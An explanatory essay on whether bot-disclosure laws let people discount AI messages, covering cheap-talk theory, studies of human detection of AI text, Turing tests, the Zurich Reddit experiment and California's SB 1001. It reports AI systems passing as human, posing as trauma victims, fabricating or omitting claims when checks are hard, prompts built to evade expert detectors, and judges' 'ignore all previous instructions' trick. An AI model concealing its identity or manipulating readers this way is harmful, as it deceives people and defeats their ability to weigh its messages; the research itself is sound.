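# Undisclosed AI authorship and whether bot-disclosure laws let people discount AI messages

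## Why a listener needs to know that the speaker is an AI

Undisclosed AI authorship is text or speech that an AI system wholly or largely produced and that people receive without being told so. A language model may have written a product review, a reply in a political discussion or an email from a stranger, while the reader assumes a person did. Bot-disclosure laws try to prevent this by requiring the operator (the person or organisation that sets an AI system to communicate with others) or the system's developer to tell people they are dealing with a machine. California has such a law, and so does the European Union, in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2026.

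One argument for bot-disclosure laws rests on source discounting, which means giving a message less weight because of who or what sent it and what that sender wants. Someone who learns that the owner's cousin wrote a glowing restaurant review will believe less of it, even though the words are the same. A reader who mistakes a machine's text for a stranger's honest opinion doesn't know to discount it in this way.

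Psychologists have studied how people do this. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, distinguish vigilance about competence (does the speaker know?) from vigilance about motives (does the speaker mean well?). For motives they use a model by Kerem Oktar and colleagues, in which a speaker chooses words to maximise

λ × (listener's payoff) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's own payoff).

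The weight λ represents the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about personal gain. The listener uses the recommendation, along with guesses about λ and what the speaker earns, to estimate how good the recommended option is. A tip from a close friend who earns nothing by it should therefore raise the listener's estimate much more than the same tip from a stranger on a $1,000 commission.

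### Cheap talk

Game theory explains more precisely how much a listener should discount a message. Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that is free to send and that the listener cannot check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. Rayco wants to put her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells Rayco the truth and Rayco believes her, because a lie would put her in the wrong job.

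Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless of her ability. She will claim high ability in either case, so her claim carries no information and Rayco should ignore it. With Farrell and Rabin's numbers, Rayco then does best by giving every applicant the undemanding job. This hurts an able Sally who tells the truth, because nothing she can say distinguishes her from a less able Sally who lies.

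Most conversations fall between these cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker who knows some quantity and a listener who must act on an estimate of it. The speaker wants the estimate to be somewhat too high, by an amount b that both of them know. Farrell and Rabin point out that the listener can't correct for this by subtracting b from the speaker's claim, because a speaker who expects a discount adds it to the claim beforehand. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker can still communicate, but only coarsely, by indicating a range in which the quantity lies.

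In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) works through a standard version in which the quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. At the border between two neighbouring ranges, the speaker must be indifferent between naming one or the other, so each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. N ranges can fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

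With b = 0.02, up to five ranges fit, and the listener learns a fair amount. With b = 0.1, only two fit, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A listener who hears "below" estimates 0.15, and one who hears "above" estimates 0.65. A speaker who knows that the quantity is 0.2 wants the listener to believe 0.3. The speaker tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is left, and the message conveys nothing. When a speaker can lie without penalty and the listener can't check the message, the match between their interests therefore limits how much a rational listener can learn from it.

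Wolitzky also states that in two extreme cases, the listener keeps their earlier belief in every equilibrium: when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and when the speaker always wants a "yes" in a choice between yes and no. A speaker can sometimes be informative when the choice has more than two options. In one of his examples, a seller who does not care which of two goods the buyer takes can credibly reveal which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A shopping assistant that earns the same commission on every product could likewise be believable about which product is better, but not about whether to buy anything.

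### How discounting limits AI persuasion

An AI system whose operator has set it to win agreement to one fixed claim looks like the extreme case of a source that readers should discount. Its messages cost almost nothing to produce, the reader often cannot check them, and it would send them whether or not the claim were true. A rational reader who knows all this should not change their beliefs, however fluent the text is. A thousand such messages are no better as evidence than one, since all of them would have arrived anyway. If people behaved like this, source discounting would limit the harm that AI persuasion could do, even as the systems improved.

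The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was a current model, makes an evolutionary argument for a similar conclusion. Human ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so an "untrusted party" should have few easy ways to change what people do in important matters through a short exchange. The essay makes this claim less confidently about long contact. Over months, a person may come to rely on an AI companion or assistant, particularly an assistant that proves right on everyday questions whose answers the person can check. The person may then extend that trust to questions they can't check.

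Short conversations with a chatbot can also change people's views. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report a July 2026 experiment with 1,500 British adults in which a chatbot shifted support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale after two to six turns of conversation. They chose issues on which people had proved persuadable before.

The argument also assumes that the listener recognises the speaker as an untrusted party. It does not protect a listener who mistakes a persuasion system for a disinterested person. People do not seem to become suspicious unprompted. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants formed a much worse impression of a message's sender when they learned that AI had generated the message. Those to whom nobody mentioned AI had practically the same impressions as those who knew that a human had written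 the whole message, even though almost half of the sample said they had used AI tools for their own messages in the previous two weeks. The study measured impressions of the sender rather than belief in a claim, so it is evidence about whether people think of AI at all, but not about how much they would discount a message if they did.

Real listeners are also less rational than the listener in the model. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews laboratory work in which receivers sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes discounted them too strongly. Farrell and Rabin remark that people neither lie as much nor question each other as much as game theory suggests they should. In one experiment, which Wu and colleagues adapted for language models, players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture. They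 then saw another player's figure, either as deliberate advice or as an answer they had secretly observed. Human players discounted the advice only slightly, moving their estimates 34% of the way towards it, compared with 37% for the observed answer.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, shows what a listener loses by not knowing the source. Suppose that a listener gives some claim a probability of 0.5 before anyone speaks. An honest human asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false (honest people make mistakes). On hearing a speaker known to be such a human assert it, the listener should believe the claim with probability

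(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

An AI persuader asserts the claim whether or not it is true, so the probabilities of hearing it, 0.8 and 0.2, both become 1. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, the same as before the message, so the listener should not change their belief.

Now let the listener be unable to tell the two apart, and let them think, correctly, that 10% of speakers are persuaders. The chance of hearing the assertion is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 if the claim is true, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 if it is false. The listener's belief moves to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.28), or about 0.75. That is too high when the speaker is a persuader and too low when the speaker is an honest human. The same calculation for other shares of persuaders gives:

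| Share of speakers who are persuaders | Belief after hearing the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The listener's belief of about 0.75 is correct on average, given what they know. Persuaders make up 10% of speakers but about 18% of those who assert the claim, because they always assert it, and the 0.75 already allows for this. But the listener can still make bad decisions because they can't tell who is speaking. Someone who needs to be 70% sure of the claim before buying a product will buy on a persuader's word, which is no evidence for it. If they need to be 78% sure, they won't buy even when an honest human's word would justify it. An accurate notice on every persuader's message would fix both errors, because the listener's belief would be 0.5 after hearing a persuader and 0.8 after hearing an honest human. A notice on only some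 of those messages would also raise the listener's belief in the persuaders' unlabelled ones.

A listener who never considers that a speaker might be an AI is worse off. They assume that no speakers are persuaders and become 80% confident in a claim whoever makes it, when only about 75% of the claims they hear this way are true. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* suggests that this situation may be more common.

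### Evidence and arguments that a listener can check

Everything so far assumes that the listener cannot check the message. But much persuasion consists of facts and reasoning that a listener can check, and the validity of a proof does not depend on the speaker's honesty.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, makes this difference precise. He considers a speaker who has a stock of facts and wants to report a selection of them that will raise the listener's belief in some claim above a threshold. He proves that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a solution to such a problem quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method can always find one quickly. Forty facts allow over a trillion selections, and in the worst case the speaker may have to search a large part of them. Once the speaker has found a selection that works, the listener only has to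 judge how probable the reported facts together make the claim.

Wojtowicz uses this to explain why people can be persuaded by facts that were public all along: they had the facts but had not put them together. A machine that is good at combining facts could then change many minds with true statements, and its listeners would have no reason to discount an argument they had followed and found sound. A disclosure law has little effect on this kind of persuasion, and arguably should not have much, since rejecting a good argument because a machine produced it is a mistake.

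The source still matters for two reasons. The first is that speakers choose which facts to report. Suppose a useless treatment has gone through ten small trials, each with an even chance of a favourable result. About five will favour it by luck. A seller who reports only those five has said nothing false, and a reader who looks up each trial will find it genuine. Wojtowicz's check covers only the facts the speaker reports, and he notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. To correct for the omissions, the reader has to ask, like Farrell and Rabin's listener, "Why would she want me to think that?"

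Economists have a separate theory for this situation, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls these situations games of verifiable disclosure. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) summarises the classic result that silence looks suspicious when evidence is easy to provide and verify, so the speaker ends up revealing the truth bit by bit. When evidence is hard to verify, silence becomes ambiguous and the pressure to reveal weakens.

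The source also matters because checking claims takes effort. If a reader could look up a statistic but doesn't, it is in practice no different from a claim they can't check. Mahmud and colleagues built a game in which one language model presents a case, mixing claims that the other side can check with claims that it can't, and another model has a limited budget for verification. They ran tournaments among five models on job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The presenting models shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as claims became easier or harder to check. A person in a chat window can also check only a little of what they read, and has to judge the rest by what they know about the speaker.

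### Identity and intent

The other limit is that an identity disclosure, meaning a notice that the speaker or author is an AI, does not establish the speaker's aims. Both b in Crawford and Sobel's model and λ in the psychological one describe those aims, which for an AI system are mostly what its operator has set it to achieve. For example, a chatbot may give disinterested answers about train times, and a human may work on commission.

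Suppose that, in the worked example, 10% of human speakers and 10% of AI speakers are persuaders, and the rest behave like the honest human. An identity disclosure then makes no difference, since the listener should move to about 0.75 with or without it. If half of AI speakers are persuaders, the disclosure should bring the listener to 0.60. The listener should move to 0.50 only after learning that this particular system would assert the claim whether or not it was true. An identity disclosure therefore helps a rational listener only to the extent that AI speakers differ from human ones in their motives or knowledge. The difference in knowledge could work against the law's purpose, because a listener who thinks AI systems are well informed may give the message more weight after learning its source.

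An intent disclosure is a notice of what the AI has been set up to persuade the listener of, and how. It gives the listener the information the theory calls for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both AI disclosures and intent disclosures, and found that only the intent disclosure weakened their chatbot's effect. Intent disclosures are also harder to write into law, because an outsider can in principle establish whether a system is an AI but has to rely on the operator to report its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

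Both kinds of notice come from an interested party. In the worked example, the listener moves to 0.75 if the persuader stays hidden and remains at 0.50 if the persuader discloses. The operators whose messages most need a notice have the strongest reason to omit it, so a disclosure rule cannot rely on their goodwill.

### The steps a disclosure law must complete

For a disclosure law to work as a safeguard against persuasion, several things have to go right in succession, and the losses multiply. To take invented figures, if the duty covers 80% of persuaders, half of their listeners take in the notice and half of those discount the message, then only 20% of the encounters end with the listener protected. The steps are these:

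1. There is a gap for the law to fill, because people cannot reliably recognise AI messages unaided.
2. The legal duty falls on the operators and developers whose systems do the persuading, and its exceptions do not let them out.
3. The notice reaches the listener, who sees it and understands it before the message has done its work.
4. The informed listener gives the message less weight.
5. Messages without a notice do not gain credibility that they have not earned.
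6. Someone finds the operators who conceal their use of AI and can act against them.

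## Testing whether people can recognise AI text unaided

A notice is useful only if readers can't already tell that an AI wrote the message. Researchers usually test this by giving participants some texts written by people and some by language models, and asking which are which. Most participants do about as well as chance. A few people who regularly write with language models do much better.

### How to read a detection test

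Two rates together measure how well a reader recognises AI text. The hit rate is the share of AI texts that the reader calls AI, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader wrongly calls AI. The two rates are the same for a reader who can't tell AI texts from human-written ones. The further the hit rate is above the false positive rate, the better the reader is at telling the texts apart.

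Many studies report only accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. If a fraction s of the texts come from an AI, then

accuracy = s × (hit rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − false positive rate).

With s at one half, every reader whose two rates are equal scores 50%, however high or low those rates are. Four invented readers show the effect:

| Reader | Hit rate | False positive rate | Accuracy if 50% of texts are AI | Accuracy if 10% of texts are AI |
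|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nearly always answers "human" | 10% | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| Nearly always answers "AI" | 90% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| Is cautious, but can tell some apart | 30% | 2% | 64% | 91% |

The coin-flipper and the two readers with fixed habits cannot tell AI text from human text, and all three get the same score in an evenly split sample. In daily life, however, the reader who nearly always answers "human" would accept 90% of AI messages as human, while the one who nearly always answers "AI" would suspect almost every human writer. In the sample with few AI texts, the reader who nearly always answers "human" scores 82% without any skill, and one who always gave that answer would score 90%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the make-up of the sample and the score that guessing would produce.

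Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 33 people with a background in machine learning to judge whether abstracts of research papers were human-written, machine-generated or human-written and then machine-edited. A small language model had generated the machine-written abstracts from the full papers and done the editing. The readers were right in 35 of 98 cases, close to the third expected from guessing. They called only 10 of the 98 abstracts fully machine-generated. These included 3 of the 33 that really were and 3 of the 32 human-written ones, so the hit rate and false positive rate were both about 9%. When asked how likely it was that a model had been involved in any way, the readers gave similar ratings to all three kinds. They seem to have suspected some machine help in general but couldn't tell which abstracts had it.

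A study that includes no human texts can't measure how well people tell AI writing from human writing. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, showed 99 Polish students dialogues about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 had generated all the dialogues, and 61.6% of the students answered that an AI was involved. Students who gave that answer 61.6% of the time, whatever they read, would have the same hit rate.

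### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. The studies gave 34 accuracy figures, 24 of them for text. Ramos counted a figure as above chance only if its whole 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, lay above 50%. Only two of the text results met this standard. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the source of narrative texts 66% of the time. The other comes from a small experiment on live conversation, discussed below. People did better with voices, where all three results were above chance, and with images, where three of seven were.

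The count of two out of 24 somewhat understates readers' ability to recognise AI text. Ramos based the width of each interval on the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each judged. Seven of the 21 text studies had eight judges or fewer. In one of these studies, two raters of applications to a physical therapy course spotted AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With two raters, even a perfect score gives an interval with a lower bound of 34%, so this study could not have passed.

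Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, from a single database, and calculated no pooled estimate because the studies differed too much. The review uses only the proportion of correct answers, so it can't show whether readers tended to answer "human". It provides stronger evidence that success is uncommon than it does about how well a typical reader performs.

The larger text studies in the review carry more weight, and most of them agree with its conclusion. In one, 600 English-speaking crowdworkers could not distinguish AI text from human text. In another, 151 consumers judged restaurant reviews with 53.2% accuracy. In a third, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written thesis excerpts and 64% of human ones, which implies a false positive rate of 36%. The lecturers had some ability, but too little to be of much use. If one excerpt in ten were written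 by AI, about 85% of those they flagged would have been written by students.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) reached the same conclusion about news text, but on weaker evidence. For *Can Humans Tell?*, they collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, who rated each news fragment on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of human and machine fragments differed by d = 0.04, or 4% of a standard deviation, which chance could easily produce. But language models wrote about 98% of the fragments. If the judgments followed that mix, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell. The six models were also old by 2026; the newest was GPT-4o. And according to the paper, every participant rated at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, over twice the number reported.

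### Wrong cues

Readers can fail to recognise AI text even when it differs from human text, because they look for the wrong things. The best-known evidence is *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), which predates the release of ChatGPT. The researchers asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host pages. Accuracy in the main experiments was between 50% and 52%. It stayed in that range when the researchers paid participants for correct answers and when they told them after each answer whether it was right.

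If participants had been guessing at random, they would have agreed with each other no more often than chance predicts. They agreed slightly more often than that, so they must have shared some cues, and the cues must have been poor. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people answer "AI" with the features that AI texts really had:

- Participants took first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs of a human author, but these were about as common in both kinds of text.
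- They took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of an AI, though all three were more common in human writing.
- They took nonsense and repetition as signs of an AI, and here they were right.

People would have judged more accurately if they had relied only on the useful cues. A separate group of readers marked texts as nonsensical or repetitive without thinking about who wrote them. A simple rule based on their marks identified the source with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for participants who were asked directly.

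Jakesch and colleagues then used the cues to mislead readers. They trained software on the participants' answers to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used it to select AI-generated profiles for new participants. Those participants called 65.7% of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.7% of profiles that people had written. An operator who knows what readers associate with a human author can produce text that passes for human more often than human-written text does.

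Later studies suggest that readers still rely on misleading cues, though the cues have changed. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers attributed human-written abstracts to a language model when the abstracts had awkward English, complicated phrases or no results. With articles by 2024 models, inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines, when people actually made more. Operators can also tune text more easily now, by describing the style they want in the model's instructions.

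Human editing may also make AI text slightly harder to recognise. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and told about half of them that software would check for AI. Judges then compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. None of the style features that Tabach measured differed between the groups, and with only 41 pieces, a few unusual ones could account for the judges' preference.

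### Live conversation

In a conversation, the listener can ask questions and see how the other side responds. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass for a person in such an exchange. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used a two-party version, in which the judge talks to either a person or a machine, and reports that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time.

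Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the stricter version, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at once. The judges, 126 American psychology students and 158 people from an online research panel, exchanged text messages with both partners for up to five minutes and then had to say which one was human. Because the judges knew that exactly one partner was an AI, a habit of answering "human" could not affect the score.

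Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of its games when its instructions told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They picked Llama 3.1, an open model, in 56% of its games with the same character. When the instructions only asked the models to convince the judge that they were human, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama 3.1. GPT-4o, tested only without the character, was picked in 21% of its games, no better than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which was picked in 23%.

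A 73% win rate means that judges identified the human in only 27% of games, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They must have noticed real differences between the partners and misinterpreted them. Their methods help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games, and the reasons they gave were most often about the partner's style, which a character description controls. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few did so. Knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use did not consistently help.

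Jones and Bergen's judges knew to look for signs of AI. An experiment by Kober, Streit and Wood, which Ramos includes in the review, tested whether that matters. Its 21 participants, all women, talked with virtual avatars controlled by either an AI or a human experimenter. Those who had been warned that their partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. The sample is too small to estimate the difference precisely, and Jones and Bergen's results show that a capable model with a well-chosen character can fool even people who have been warned. Still, the experiment suggests that people may miss signs they could have used because they aren't looking for any.

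### Why suspicion matters for discounting

Bayes' rule shows how suspicion and skill combine. The cautious reader in the table above flags 30% of AI texts and 2% of human ones, so a text that looks suspicious to them is 15 times as likely if an AI wrote it. If that reader thinks that 10% of texts come from an AI, a suspicious one does so with probability

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.63.

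If they think only 1% do, the answer falls to 0.13. If it never occurs to them that AI might have written a message, they won't take an odd phrase as a sign of it, and their skill is of no use.

Suspicion has some value even for a reader who can't recognise AI text, as the first section's worked example showed, but a reader who suspects everyone also discounts honest people. Knowing whether a particular speaker is an AI avoids this, and it can make a large difference. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026) found that the AI had an advantage only when they labelled it as human.

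Most detection tests tell participants that some of the texts come from an AI and ask them to find those texts. In ordinary life nobody asks people to look, so even near-chance results on these tests probably overstate how often people recognise AI messages.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

One field case gives some idea of what happens when nobody asks readers to look for AI text. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the replies that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated replies there without telling the members or the moderators. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments. The number of accounts is 13 in heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, but Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*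 mentions dozens. The forum's own rules banned both undisclosed AI use and automated accounts, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

Some accounts claimed experiences that would have given their opinions extra weight if true. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports, citing the moderators, that they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. If a disclosure had told readers that the author was an AI, they would also have known that the experience was invented.

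iAfrica quotes a draft of the findings. The researchers wrote that the forum's users never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments. They also claimed that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed.

Neither claim has been peer reviewed, and the team decided not to publish the study. Silence is also weak evidence that people noticed nothing, since members may have suspected an account and moved on. The researchers also read every comment before posting it and could have held back any that sounded odd, although they said the purpose was to stop harmful content. Still, if the draft is right, nobody raised the alarm in four months, even though members of this forum read replies critically and could have invoked its rule against AI text.

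The main ethical objection is that the researchers deceived and tried to influence people who had not agreed to take part. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted by Retraction Watch, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. According to iAfrica, the researchers also falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

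Before the study began, a university ethics committee warned that it would be exceptionally challenging and recommended changes, but the committee's decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts. The moderators opposed publication because they feared it would encourage more such experiments, so a better-documented repeat on a forum whose users are unaware of it is unlikely.

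### Readers who can tell

The strongest evidence that people can recognise AI text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (2025). They hired nine native English speakers through a freelancing site to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were AI-generated. Each batch contained 30 articles from American publications and 30 that a language model wrote from the same titles and subtitles.

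Four of the nine people did not use language models for writing. In the first batch, where GPT-4o wrote the AI articles, they called 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones AI, which is close to guessing, but they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five often used language models for editing, copywriting or creative writing. They called 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones in the same batch AI, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

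These five then judged four more batches. Russell and colleagues took the answer that at least three of them gave as the group's verdict, and it was wrong on one article out of 300. Only one of the commercial detectors in the comparison did as well. The individual results were less even:

| Source of the AI articles | Hit rate of the majority vote | Hit rates of the five readers | False positive rates of the five readers |
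|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87–97% | 0–7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 87–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid AI habits | 100% | 0–100% | 0–23% |

The last batch of articles was designed to fool the five readers. Russell and colleagues paid them to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would escape a reader who used it. Jakesch and colleagues had tried something similar on ordinary readers, but here it defeated only one person, who caught none of the 30 AI articles. That reader had already missed most of o1-pro's ordinary articles because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

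The other four had better clues. Readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of all explanations, particularly words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed recurring sentence patterns, quotations in which every expert spoke the same way, and avoidance of the plain word "says". One reader paid attention to names, which helped because an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Their majority vote was more accurate than most individuals because the readers relied on different features and so seldom made the same mistake.

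Five people are enough to show that the skill exists, but too few to show how common it is. Russell and colleagues found the first by chance, when only one person in an initial group of five scored high. They then recruited four others with a similar background, and all four did well, so the background probably matters.

Other kinds of experience seem to help less. In studies that Ramos reviewed, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from a colleague's, and eight experienced surgical reviewers had difficulty with abstracts in their own field. Having used language models is not enough on its own either. Akpinar and colleagues' participants had all used them and still did no better than chance, though they were judging short abstracts in a standard form that leaves little room for style. Russell and colleagues' readers had long articles and years of practice revising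 this kind of prose.

Ordinary readers therefore can't count on this skill, because most of them lack it, and the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study didn't realise they lacked it. Even experienced readers see most online messages in conditions that make AI text harder to spot than it was in the experiment, where they were paid for each judgment, explained it in writing and knew that some of the articles were AI-generated. A two-line comment also contains far fewer clues than an article.

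Even a reader who was good at spotting AI text would often accuse honest writers if few texts were AI-written. A reader who flagged 93% of AI texts and 3% of human ones would be right in about three quarters of their accusations if 10% of texts were AI-written, but in fewer than a quarter if only 1% were.

A few skilled readers could protect others by replying to suspicious comments, since one convincing reply would alert everyone who read it. Large forums presumably have such readers, but the Zurich draft, if accurate, suggests that none of them spoke up on r/changemyview. In a private chat or an email, no third person is there to warn the recipient.

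The experiment also used old models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro all date from 2024), but text from newer models still contains signs of its origin. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the best language models of late 2026 recognise AI prose with almost no false positives, and that the features these models cite match those known from earlier research. A person who knows these signs should be able to spot some of them, though software may also pick up patterns that people can't.

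None of the five readers had seen text from a model like o1-pro before, but four adapted at once, which suggests that much of what they knew applied to AI writing in general. The fifth went from catching 93% of paraphrased GPT-4o articles to 17% of o1-pro's, which shows how quickly a clue can stop working when a new model writes less formally. No published experiment appears to have tested experienced readers on text from 2026 models, so it is unknown which outcome is now more typical.

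## Deciding who must disclose: California's bot law and later US state laws

Most people can't recognise AI text unaided, so a disclosure law has to require someone to tell them. California passed the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), in September 2018. It took effect on 1 July 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. According to *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an ABTL article by the litigator Richard Schwartz, legislators were mainly worried about automated social media accounts that had made contentious opinions look popular before the 2016 election, and about bots that inflated follower counts or left reviews. The law is better suited to those accounts than to what language models can do now.

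### The elements of SB 1001

SB 1001 makes up sections 17940 to 17943 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Under the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), an operator breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

1. The operator uses a bot, which means an automated online account with "all or substantially all" of its posts and other actions "not the result of a person".
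2. The bot communicates or interacts online with a person in California.
3. The operator intends to mislead that person about the bot's "artificial identity".
4. The operator's purpose in doing so is to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the message.
5. The operator wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The statute applies to the operator, meaning the "person" who uses the bot, and that term includes companies, associations and government bodies. It does not cover a developer that only supplies the underlying model, because that developer does not use the bot. The operator can be anywhere, since only the listener must be in California.

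The legislature did not explain how much automation "substantially all" requires. Schwartz suggests that a customer-service account that asks a few automatic questions before an employee takes over might not count as a bot, even though a machine handles much of the exchange. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, welcomed the definition in a post after the governor signed the bill. EFF thought the definition would exclude simple tools such as holiday auto-replies and scheduled tweets.

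Lawyers disagree about how hard it is to prove that an operator meant to mislead people about the bot's identity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018) predicts that the intent requirement will make cases harder for prosecutors and plaintiffs. But Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* suggests that a prosecutor may only have to show that a company deliberately used a bot that people could reasonably mistake for a human and did not tell them it was a bot.

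Summaries of the law often omit its requirement of deception about content. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, describes SB 1001 as a ban on bots that pose as humans to induce transactions or influence elections. But the statute also requires the operator to hide the bot's identity in order to deceive people about what it tells them. On the most natural reading, an operator whose bot poses as a human but makes only true and fair statements does not break the law. A prosecutor could argue that misleading people about who is speaking also deceives them about content. But that reading would make the words about content redundant, and courts usually try to give every phrase of a statute some effect.

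This element fits badly with source discounting. Listeners most need to know the source when they can't check the message, as with a recommendation, a prediction or a one-sided selection of facts. Those are also the messages a prosecutor would find hardest to prove deceptive.

The last element, a sale or a vote, may be broader than it looks. Cooley advises companies that this element could cover a customer-service bot that gently encourages customers to renew a subscription. Cooley also points out that the Russian accounts of 2016 posted about race and immigration as well as candidates, so a bot that never mentions an election could still be trying to influence one.

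### Disclosure as a defence

SB 1001 prohibits a kind of deception using bots, but operators aren't liable if they disclose that the account is a bot. An operator whose conduct lacks any one of the prohibition's five elements need not disclose anything, so Californians can't take the absence of a notice as a sign that the speaker is human.

The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot communicates with. The statute does not specify its wording, size, position or timing. Schwartz thought the word "bot" in an account's name or biography would probably be enough. Robert Hertzberg, the state senator who wrote the bill, ran a Twitter account called @Bot_Hertzberg partly to show how a bot could disclose itself.

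The defence covers only SB 1001, which leaves other legal duties in place. Cooley notes that a company may still be liable under California's general consumer law if its chatbot misleads customers about a product, even if the chatbot is openly artificial.

### The claim about ten million visitors

Lawyers and campaigners have often described SB 1001 as applying only to websites with at least ten million monthly visitors from the United States. EFF made this claim in its 2018 post and praised the limit for sparing small businesses and community forums. Schwartz made the same claim and concluded that the law does not affect bots on retail websites.

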